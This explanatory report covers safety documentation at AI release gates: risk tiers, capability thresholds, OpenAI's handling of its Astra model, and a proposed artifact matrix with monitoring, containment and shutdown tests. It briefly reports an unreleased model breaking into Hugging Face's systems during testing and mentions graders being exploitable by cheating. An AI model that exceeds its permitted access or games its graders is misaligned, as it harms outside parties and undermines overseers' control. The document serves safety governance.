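# Safety documents required at each gate before an AI system is released

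## What a release gate is and what it asks for

A release gate is a decision point in the development of an AI system. The developer may take the system past it only when certain documents and test results exist, meet criteria the developer set beforehand, and have been signed by someone with the authority to approve them. Each of these documents or results is an artifact, which means a reviewer can inspect it and it has an author, a date and a version. Examples include a test report and a record of where a dataset came from.

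OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such gate in detail. It covers AI abilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Before OpenAI deploys a model that might be dangerous in one of these areas, it runs automated tests on the model. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold (a defined level of dangerous ability), find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

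A model that has crossed a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur in the proposed deployment, matches each to the protections against it, gives evidence of how well those protections work, and estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains despite them. The panel can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them too weak and propose stronger ones or a narrower deployment.

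The panel only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the residual risk, and OpenAI says its leadership can decide without the panel. Leadership also appoints the panel's members, for one-year terms. On paper, the board of directors can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can review decisions and demand reports. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing.

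### Phase gates, and how they came to machine learning

Gates of this kind are much older than AI. In the phase-gate process, a common method of product development, a company splits a project into phases separated by gates. At each gate, a manager or committee compares the project team's deliverables with the gate's criteria and decides whether the project goes ahead, waits, returns to an earlier phase for rework, or stops. NASA reviewed its projects this way in the 1960s.

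Product gates often combine two kinds of criteria. The committee answers each must-meet criterion yes or no, and a single no can end the project. It scores the should-meet criteria and adds up the scores, so a large market can make up for a technical weakness. Safety requirements should be must-meet criteria, because good sales prospects don't make a model that helps someone build a weapon any less dangerous.

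Recent decisions by AI companies fit the older pattern fairly well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company can also hold a project much earlier. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved the start of its next model's main training run from November 2026 to January. It wanted better security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend.

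Critics of phase gates usually object that the gates suit work that moves in one direction, which machine learning rarely does. A team trains a model, finds a fault, traces it to the data, changes the data and trains again. Changing one part also tends to change how the others behave.

In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) tried to keep the gates while allowing work to return to earlier stages. They adapted NASA's scale for rating the maturity of spacecraft technology into ten levels, from 0 (an idea and some mathematics) to 9 (a system in use), with a review at the end of each. The team presents its work, the requirements and the checks for each requirement. The reviewers either "graduate" the technology or list what is still missing. A system is rated no more mature than its least mature part.

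The review panel grows as the project gets closer to real users. The head of the laboratory reviews the work alone at Level 0, and fellow researchers review it at Level 1. Engineers join at Level 3 and product managers around Level 4. At Level 8, the panel represents everyone with a stake in the system. It checks the evidence for every technical and product requirement and decides whether and when to deploy.

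Lavin and colleagues' scheme includes "switchbacks", in which a component drops to a lower level and must pass that level's reviews again. Any change to a component of a deployed system sends it back at least to Level 7, where engineers integrate it with other systems. In one example, a team working on a project to detect meteors with networks of cameras tried a new way of using its unlabelled images at Level 8. The team found the method promising and sent it back to Level 7 for the next version so that the rest of the project could carry on. At Level 9, owners repeat the review at intervals for as long as the system runs.

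Lavin and colleagues offer only modest evidence that their scheme works. They present case studies, several from their own projects, and their judgement that problems would otherwise have surfaced later. They also concede that the full scheme is overkill for simple uses. Timing is a bigger problem for the most capable models. Lavin and colleagues designed the levels mainly to produce reliable products and put the go/no-go decision just before deployment, which is late for a model that could do damage while its developers are still testing it.

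### Activities, artifacts and criteria

Testing is an activity, the test report is an artifact, and the passing score is a criterion. A gate requires all three, but people often substitute one for another.

Suppose a developer claims that its model will refuse to help with a biological weapon. The activity is red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers and try to get round the refusals. The artifact is the written account of what they tried, how often they succeeded and how much effort it took. For the criterion, OpenAI chooses an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and a way to measure it. The panel can't check a team's statement that "we red-teamed the model" without the written account. If the team brings a report but no threshold, the reviewers have to decide what is good enough after they have seen the result, perhaps a week before launch.

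Published documents often report test results but omit the threshold for release. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on its image generator of that name, describes tests that a group outside the development team ran on data it kept out of training. The results went to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which makes the release decisions. In one test, the group generated 100 images for each of 140 professions. In 59% of the images, the person appeared to have one of the three lightest skin tones on a ten-tone scale, an improvement on 71% for the previous model. The report doesn't give a percentage at which the council would have refused release, though the council may have had an unpublished one.

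A criterion can inform the decision at a gate without determining it. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated capability tests in advance and calls them "indicative thresholds". The panel then weighs the scores with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests are. This keeps a flawed test from deciding the outcome, but it also lets the panel explain away the result of a sound test, which is a reason to record why the panel departed from a score.

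### The main documents

Five kinds of document come up again and again at these gates.

- A datasheet describes a dataset: where the data came from, how the developer collected and processed it, what it contains and what it is unsuitable for.
- A model card is a short description of a trained model, with its intended uses, its measured performance and its limits.
- A system card is the public document that reports a model's evaluations, safeguards and known risks at release. It usually covers the model together with the product around it.
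- A safeguards report is an account of the protections around a model and the evidence that they work.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

Companies draw the line between a model card and a system card in different places. They also use some of these documents internally. According to *Imagen 3*, Google DeepMind staff write an internal model card before release so that reviewers get safety and performance figures in a consistent form.

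Lavin and colleagues think a model card alone is not enough for a language model used where mistakes have serious consequences. Their document, the TRL Card, starts at Level 0 and grows with the project. The example card in their paper, for a tool that sorts images of brain tissue, gives the tool's accuracy (above 0.97 on the five main brain cancer types) and the conditions on which that number depends: the images must come from exactly the same sensor as the training images, a human expert must stay involved, and nobody has validated the tool for other diseases. A reviewer who saw only the accuracy would probably approve uses that the developers never tested.

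Unlike the other four documents, a safety case must conclude that the system is safe enough and show why the evidence supports that conclusion. A system card, for example, can list twenty test results and leave the reader to interpret them. AI developers are still learning to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

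### Six gates

No single published standard defines the gates for AI. Lavin and colleagues define ten levels. OpenAI describes three stages (research in closed-off test environments, use by its own employees, and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. The six gates below combine such schemes. Organisations divide and name them differently, and sometimes merge two into one meeting.

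| Gate | What the reviewers decide |
|---|---|
| Design review | Whether to start building, given the system's purpose and foreseeable dangers |
| Data sign-off | Whether the developer may train on the data it has gathered |
| Training and internal-use review | Whether training may start or continue, and whether staff may use the model |
| Evaluation sign-off | Whether the test evidence is complete and sound |
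| Release decision | Whether to release the system, to whom and on what conditions |
| Post-deployment review | Whether the system may stay in use or must return to an earlier gate |

The amount of evidence each gate requires depends on the system's risk tier, which the developer assigns according to how much harm the system could do.

Companies are most likely to merge two gates, evaluation sign-off and the release decision. At evaluation sign-off, reviewers judge evidence about the release candidate, which is the exact version of the model with its prompts, tools and safeguards. At the release decision, someone accepts a risk on the company's behalf. A good reason to keep the gates separate is that anyone who does both at once will be tempted to judge weak evidence too favorably when the launch is important. OpenAI's framework has a version of this split, in which the panel assesses the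 reports and the chief executive accepts the risk.

Three of the six gates come before there is a finished model to evaluate. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Asianet Newsable reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.

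### Release happens in steps

Developers usually release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then to a limited group of outsiders, then to anyone with an account. Some also publish the weights for anyone to download. Approval for one stage does not cover the next. Under OpenAI's framework, a significant change in how people can use an existing model triggers a new review if the earlier reports no longer apply. The framework lists releasing the weights as an example of such a change.

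Internal use carries risk even though the developer can end it at any moment, because it puts the model close to the company's code, computers and research. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale internal deployment. At the next level, Critical, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Asianet Newsable reported that Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

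With limited access, the developer chooses its users, checks their identities, and widens the group while watching for abuse. With general access, the developer mostly no longer chooses the users. The model still runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor use, ban accounts, fix weaknesses when someone finds them, or withdraw the model.

A developer loses that control when it releases a model's weights openly. It can stop offering the files, but it cannot recall the copies other people have already made, and those people can run the model on their own machines without anyone monitoring its use.

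Releasing a model's weights changes which safety arguments a developer can make when deciding on release. OpenAI lists three claims that a developer can make about malicious users: that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Once anyone can download the weights, the claims about monitoring and trustworthy users mostly no longer apply. The claim that the model will not give dangerous help must still hold after fine-tuning, which is further training that a user can do to remove the model's refusals. OpenAI therefore includes fine-tuning in its capability tests when it plans to release the weights.

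OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. If that happens after release, a developer can restrict or take down a model on its own servers following a post-deployment review, but with open weights it can only change the next version. Reviewers who approve an open-weight release have only the evidence available that day to judge what other people may later do with the model, so they need a wider margin of safety than they would for a model they could switch off.

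## Deciding how much evidence a system needs

A model that can break into a bank needs more review before release than a spelling checker does. Developers usually decide how much review a system needs by its risk tier, which they assign early and revise as they learn more. Every system needs a minimum package of documents. The tier determines what the developer must add, how strong the evidence must be, how independent the reviewers must be, and how senior the person who signs must be. The artifact matrix is a table that shows which documents are due at each gate for a given tier.

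### Tiers in aviation, medicine and government

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published DO-178C in 2011, and aviation regulators accept it as a way to show that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if the software failed, then use that to assign the software to one of five levels. Each level has a set of objectives that the developer must meet, such as showing that tests cover every requirement.

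| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, with a heavy extra load on the crew or some injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

From Level C to Level A, a higher level mostly means better proof of the same things. The number of objectives hardly rises, but the number that someone other than the author must check rises sixfold. The tests also get harder. At Level C they must run every statement in the code, at Level B they must also take every branch, and at Level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

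The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used two documentation levels for medical device software since 2023. A manufacturer should submit Enhanced documentation if a flaw in the software could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, and Basic documentation otherwise. Both include a description of the software, its requirements, a risk analysis and the results of tests on the whole system. Enhanced documentation adds the detailed design, as well as test plans and results for individual units of code and their integration. The manufacturer chooses the level by assessing the risk as if there were no risk controls. If a pump's software could deliver a fatal dose, the pump needs Enhanced documentation even if a separate alarm would probably catch the error.

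Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. A department fills in a questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four impact levels, from brief and reversible effects at Level I to permanent ones at Level IV. The software may make the final decision without a human only at Levels I and II. Experts must review any system at Level II or above, and a Level IV system also needs the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

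Canada's questionnaire gives credit for safeguards, unlike the FDA's test. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation gets 15% off its risk score, which can be enough to lower its level. The FDA's approach is safer for an AI model with dangerous abilities, because if good safeguards could lower the model's level, the developer would need less evidence that the safeguards are good. OpenAI sets a model's level by its abilities, and the Safeguards Report then has to show that the protections are strong enough for that level.

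### What puts an AI system in a higher tier

The aviation, medical and Canadian schemes all start from a known use. That approach also works for an AI system with a single use. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes systems for hiring or credit scoring as high-risk because of their purpose. The approach works badly for a general-purpose model. The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable AI can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs a specific task. A developer can list "coding assistant" as the intended use, but the same model may also contain detailed knowledge of virology.

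Lawmakers have therefore often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning society-wide risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A bill in the US Congress from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25, but its rules would cover only companies with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*.

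Compute is useful at design review because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and few other numbers are available when there is no model to test. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill makes the threshold hard to change, because a new definition proposed by the energy secretary would take effect only if Congress approved it. Anthropic's size test has a different gap, since a company below both money limits would be exempt however dangerous its model turned out to be.

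It is better to use training compute to decide who must run dangerous-capability tests, and then let the test results set the tier. A model that does well on hacking tests then goes up a tier, regardless of how much compute it took to train or what use its maker sells it for.

Access to tools matters as well, because a model that can only write text can do less damage than the same model with a command line and an internet connection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring rules based on both capability and tool access. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's earlier flagship, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it monitors every use with tools. Giving an old model a new tool can be a bigger change than replacing it with a slightly better model,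 so developers should assign a tier to the whole release candidate, including its tools, rather than to the model alone.

### The thresholds at three developers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists capability thresholds first among the elements that the policies share. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds, but the companies wrote them separately and the levels don't match exactly.

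OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Broadly, a model at High makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at Critical opens new ones. In biology, a model at High can give real help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model at Critical can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process itself if connected to laboratory equipment. In AI research, a model at High is worth as much to every OpenAI researcher as a strong mid-career engineer working as an assistant.

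Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

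These definitions come from the second version of the framework, which OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI is already rewriting the framework as models approach or reach the critical thresholds.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High threshold and CB-2 to its Critical threshold, but a model could meet one company's threshold but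 not the other's.

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which are the points at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 from 17 April, added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level, which is sensible because strong protections take time to build.

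One company can have two sets of tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track the last two as separate categories. According to OpenAI (2026), the newer document shows how the company's practices fit Californian and European legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. A reviewer therefore needs to know which framework a tier comes from to interpret it.

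### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

Developers release many models that are smaller or cheaper than one they have already tested, or only slightly different from it. Running the full set of dangerous-capability tests on each one would take skilled testers away from the models that most need testing.

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Normally the reference model has been through the code's full assessment, its developer has judged its risk acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. The developer must also know the reference model well, including how it works and what protections it has.

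The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. And it must have no known difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or protections that could be expected to raise the risk.

If the model passes, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model for monitoring after release. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so it might rely on the predecessor's result for biological weapons and still need outside testing for cyberattacks.

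The condition on tools and protections is probably the most useful of the three. If a developer makes an assessed model slightly smaller and connects it to a web browser, its benchmark scores might fall, but it could now act on other people's websites, which the earlier assessment didn't cover. The benchmarks are the weak point, because two models can get the same score on a short biology test but differ a good deal in a long project. The developer may only discover the difference by running the tests it hoped to skip.

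### Astra's provisional tier

Test results often arrive before anyone can interpret them properly. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows what a developer can do in the meantime.

In early August 2026, OpenAI ran internal evaluations of Astra, then unreleased, and the model did much better at cybersecurity and long coding tasks than expected of a High model. On the night of 6 August, after adding expert assessments to the scores, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI called the evaluations preliminary and had not shown that Astra met the definition of Critical, but it stopped treating the model as only High.

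OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, limited its access to networks and tools, protected its weights more strongly, and began monitoring every setting in which it acted on its own. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. When it later released the model, it restricted access to the model's strongest cyber functions.

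When stricter controls start matters more than the final label. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation before changing anything, a Critical model would have spent those 25 days under High controls while staff were testing its ability to attack computer systems. A provisional tier reverses the burden of proof, because the developer applies the stricter rules first and lowers the tier if the evidence later allows it.

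Nobody can strictly rule out much about a large model, and a company could use the phrase "cannot rule out" for every release or for none. A developer can avoid this by writing down beforehand which results create enough doubt to justify the phrase, such as scores above a set mark on two different tests, and which further tests would settle the matter. It should also set a date for the decision, or the provisional tier may become permanent by default.

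### The cost of a wrong tier

By 18 August, the stricter regime had led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. A significant number of research workloads were waiting for engineers to move them into more secure environments. Monitoring required extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used for the inference it covered (running a model, as opposed to training it).

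Astra's tier explains only part of the slowdown. OpenAI attributes it both to the preliminary evidence about Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The slowdown is still a fair guide to what a top tier involves. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which suggests that some of that work had been delayed too. A tier set too high also keeps a useful model from people who could do good with it, such as defenders looking for flaws in their own software.

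The Hugging Face incident better illustrates the other mistake. Before it, OpenAI had in effect tiered its own activities by risk. It concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not cover every training or test run in which a model used tools. It has since extended monitoring to the runs it had ranked lower.

A little arithmetic shows why it makes sense to err upwards. Let p be the probability that a model really belongs in the higher tier. Let H be the expected damage if it does and the developer leaves out the higher tier's controls, and let D be the cost of applying those controls to a model that doesn't need them. On average, the higher tier is worth applying when

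pH > (1 − p)D, which is the same as p > D / (D + H).

If H is 99 times as large as D, a 1% probability of the higher tier is enough. Nobody knows the true values for a model like Astra, so developers can't decide by the formula alone. But it shows that a developer who waits until the higher tier is more likely than not is assuming that the two mistakes are equally harmful. They seldom are, because a delayed training run can restart the next month, but the theft of weights or the release of a pathogen can't be reversed.

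The developer bears D, but most of H falls on other people. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore choose too low a tier, even if it calculates them honestly.

### Who should do the grading

Developers write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether their own models have crossed them, so even honest developers can end up with definitions that suit them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High threshold for cyberattacks "pretty vague". It also objected that the definition depends on automation, since a model might give human attackers a massive boost well before it automates their work. It said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high, but less than sixteen months after publishing that definition, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that a model had reached it.

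Outsiders can't easily check the grades either. Brundage et al. (2026) say outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's is thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would let the government seek to block a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold defines what the company tracks, while the one in Anthropic's bill defines when a court may step in. Even so, the financial thresholds differ by at least a factor of 100, and a common scale would have to use one of them or explain the difference.

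*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)*, an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies set the scale instead of companies. The agencies responsible for standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards for each level. They would model the levels on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would test the hazard levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

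A scale like this would give "Critical" one meaning across the industry and prevent a company from changing the threshold just before a launch. But the comparison with nuclear material is only partly right. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, while a capability test can miss an ability that someone else elicits a month later with better prompts or tools. The agencies would have to revise the scale often, and they would still need people who could judge doubtful results.

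OpenAI has instead proposed a shared limit on general ability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea on 22 November 2026. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported that he wants developers to commit to staying within agreed limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the proposal eight days later, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

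The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower number. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wants to use it alongside other evaluations. To pass the first limit, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor its model reliably.

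Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that developers can follow throughout training, long before a model is ready to be tested for hacking. But it depends on the text and on how each company divides text into tokens. Pachocki concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, according to Infocom, a Greek technology publication that cites TechCrunch. Infocom also reports that OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Connecting a model to a new tool wouldn't change its perplexity. Developers could use perplexity to decide when to look more closely, but it can't replace separate tiers for biology and cyberattacks.

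OpenAI wants a common limit because of competition. It says that its pause in September hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Its proposal does not include a way to enforce the limits. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants limits enforced by law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that his 30 November outline would require companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further, and would back independent tests with government power to block a model. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thinks that is too weak and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In a tier scheme, his ban would amount to a top tier of systems that could not be released whatever the evidence.

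Proposals differ on who would apply whatever scale the industry or a government adopts. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would place federal examiners inside the companies with full access to models and facilities. A panel advising California's governor prefers licensed auditors. The panel asks the state to consider assigning evaluations to them so that developers no longer pick their own auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told the California Senate in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because the auditors want to keep working with them. A state-assigned auditor would have less to lose by telling a company that its model belongs one tier higher.

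## Laying out the artifact matrix

The artifact matrix has a row for each document and a column for each gate, and it lists who writes and who signs each document. Teams use the columns to see what to bring to their next review, and reviewers use the rows to check how complete a document should be at the current gate.

### Tables from space engineering

Space engineers already plan software projects this way. ECSS (2025), which writes the common standards for European space projects, lists a software project's documents in a table with six columns, one for each review from system requirements to operational readiness. Ticks mark the reviews at which each document is due. The unit test report is due at one review, the user manual at three and the verification report at all six.

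A matrix for AI is more useful if each cell shows whether the team must create, update or freeze the document, because a tick shows only that the document is due. For example, the security analysis report is due at five of the reviews. At the first, reviewers check that the team has identified the risks properly. Later they check how the software's architecture and detailed design affect those risks, and whether the team has put its planned protections in place. At the acceptance review, they decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable.

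ECSS also adjusts its standard in advance to categories of software criticality, much as an AI developer would adjust its matrix to risk tiers. An older NASA rulebook handles exceptions with a compliance matrix, which has one column for whether the project complies with each requirement and another for the reasons behind any tailoring (changing or dropping a requirement). A project can leave something out, but reviewers can then see the gap and the reason for it in the table.

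### The full matrix

The matrix below draws on developers' frameworks, government schemes and engineering practice, but no published standard contains it. An organisation would adapt the job titles and criteria to its own structure.

In the gate columns, C means the artifact is due for the first time. U means its owner checks it against the current system and revises it where necessary. F means the approver freezes the artifact by signing a final version that nobody may edit. If the system changes later, the owner issues a new version and keeps the old one. CF means the owner creates the artifact and the approver freezes it at the same gate, and a dash means nothing new is due. "Executive" is the person who accepts the residual risk.

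The minimum package has twelve artifacts.

| Artifact | Design | Data | Training and internal use | Evaluation | Release | Post-deployment | Owner | Approver | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System description | C | U | U | F | – | U | Product lead | Engineering head | Names the model, tools, users and uses |
| Tier record | C | U | U | U | F | U | Product lead | Safety lead | Gives evidence for the tier |
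| Hazard and threat analysis | C | U | U | U | F | U | Safety lead | Executive | Assigns every hazard to someone |
| Evaluation plan | C | U | F | – | – | U | Evaluation lead | Safety lead | Gives each hazard a test and a pass mark |
| Data documentation | – | C | U | F | – | U | Data lead | Legal lead | Shows the source and permitted use of all data |
| Security review | – | – | C | U | F | U | Security engineer | Security lead | Leaves no serious flaw open |
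| Evaluation report | – | – | – | CF | – | U | Evaluation lead | Safety lead | Reports every planned test, including failures |
| Safeguards description | – | – | – | – | CF | U | Product lead | Safety lead | Matches a protection to each remaining hazard |
| Model card | – | – | – | – | CF | U | Product lead | Evaluation lead | Agrees with the evaluation report |
| Monitoring and incident plan | – | – | – | – | CF | U | Operations lead | Security lead | Names who can switch the system off at any hour |
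| Decision record | – | – | – | – | CF | – | Product lead | Executive | States the decision, its conditions and the accepted risk |
| Review report | – | – | – | – | – | CF | Operations lead | Executive | Compares live results with the pass marks |

Systems in the highest tier also need twelve add-ons, two at each gate. A developer with more than two tiers can require some of these add-ons in the middle tiers. The graders in the fourth row are programs that score a model's work during training. The safety panel is a group of senior reviewers like the one at OpenAI.

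| Add-on | Design | Data | Training and internal use | Evaluation | Release | Post-deployment | Owner | Approver | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability forecast | C | U | F | – | – | – | Research lead | Safety lead | States expected scores and a score that stops training |
| Containment and weight-security plan | C | U | U | U | F | U | Security lead | Executive | Puts controls in place before the model needs them |
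| Hazardous-content filtering evidence | – | C | U | F | – | – | Data lead | Safety lead | Keeps missed content in a sample below a set limit |
| Review of training environments and graders | – | C | U | F | – | – | Training lead | Reviewer from another team | Leaves no known way to score by cheating |
| Training safety case | – | – | C | F | – | – | Training lead | Safety panel | Answers the panel's objections |
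| Test of monitoring and shutdown | – | – | C | U | F | U | Operations lead | Security lead | Catches planted misbehaviour and stops the model in a set time |
| Dangerous-capability report | – | – | – | CF | – | U | Evaluation lead | Safety panel | Places the model against each capability threshold |
| Outside evaluation report | – | – | – | CF | – | U | Outside evaluator | Safety panel | Confirms that the evaluator had enough access |
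| Safeguards report | – | – | – | – | CF | U | Safety lead | Safety panel | Shows that each protection meets its threshold under attack |
| Independently reviewed safety case | – | – | – | – | CF | U | Safety lead | Outside reviewer | Answers the reviewer's objections or records them |
| Periodic risk report | – | – | – | – | – | CF | Safety lead | Executive | Covers every incident and change since the last report |
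| Re-evaluation schedule | – | – | – | – | – | C | Evaluation lead | Safety panel | Sets dates and events that lead to new tests |

The evaluation plan and the capability forecast freeze at the same gate, before the main evaluations begin, so that nobody can lower a pass mark or change the forecast after seeing the results. The tier record stays open until the release decision, since test results may change the tier. Someone other than the owner approves each artifact.

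Several artifacts can share one file. A small team could put its system description, tier record and hazard analysis on three pages of one document, as long as each part has its own date, owner and signature.

### A chatbot and a coding agent

Two invented examples show how the matrix works. In the first, an online furniture shop is building a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and returns. The shop licenses the underlying model from another company and gives the chatbot read-only access to customers' orders. The worst likely outcomes are a wrong answer about a refund or a leaked address, so the chatbot goes in the lowest tier.

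At design review, the shop's team brings four short documents. The evaluation plan requires the chatbot to answer 95% of test questions correctly and never to reveal another customer's order in 500 attempts by testers. While preparing the data documentation, the team finds phone numbers in old chat logs and removes them. During the security review, the team finds that the chatbot's account can read every order in the database, and an engineer limits it to the orders of the customer in the conversation. The chatbot passes its tests with 96% correct answers and no leaks. The team writes the four release documents, the executive signs the decision record, and the first review report is due three months later.

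The second system is a coding agent from a company that trains its own models. The agent writes software, runs commands and browses the web. The company's previous model came close to its capability threshold for cyberattacks, so the agent starts in the highest tier.

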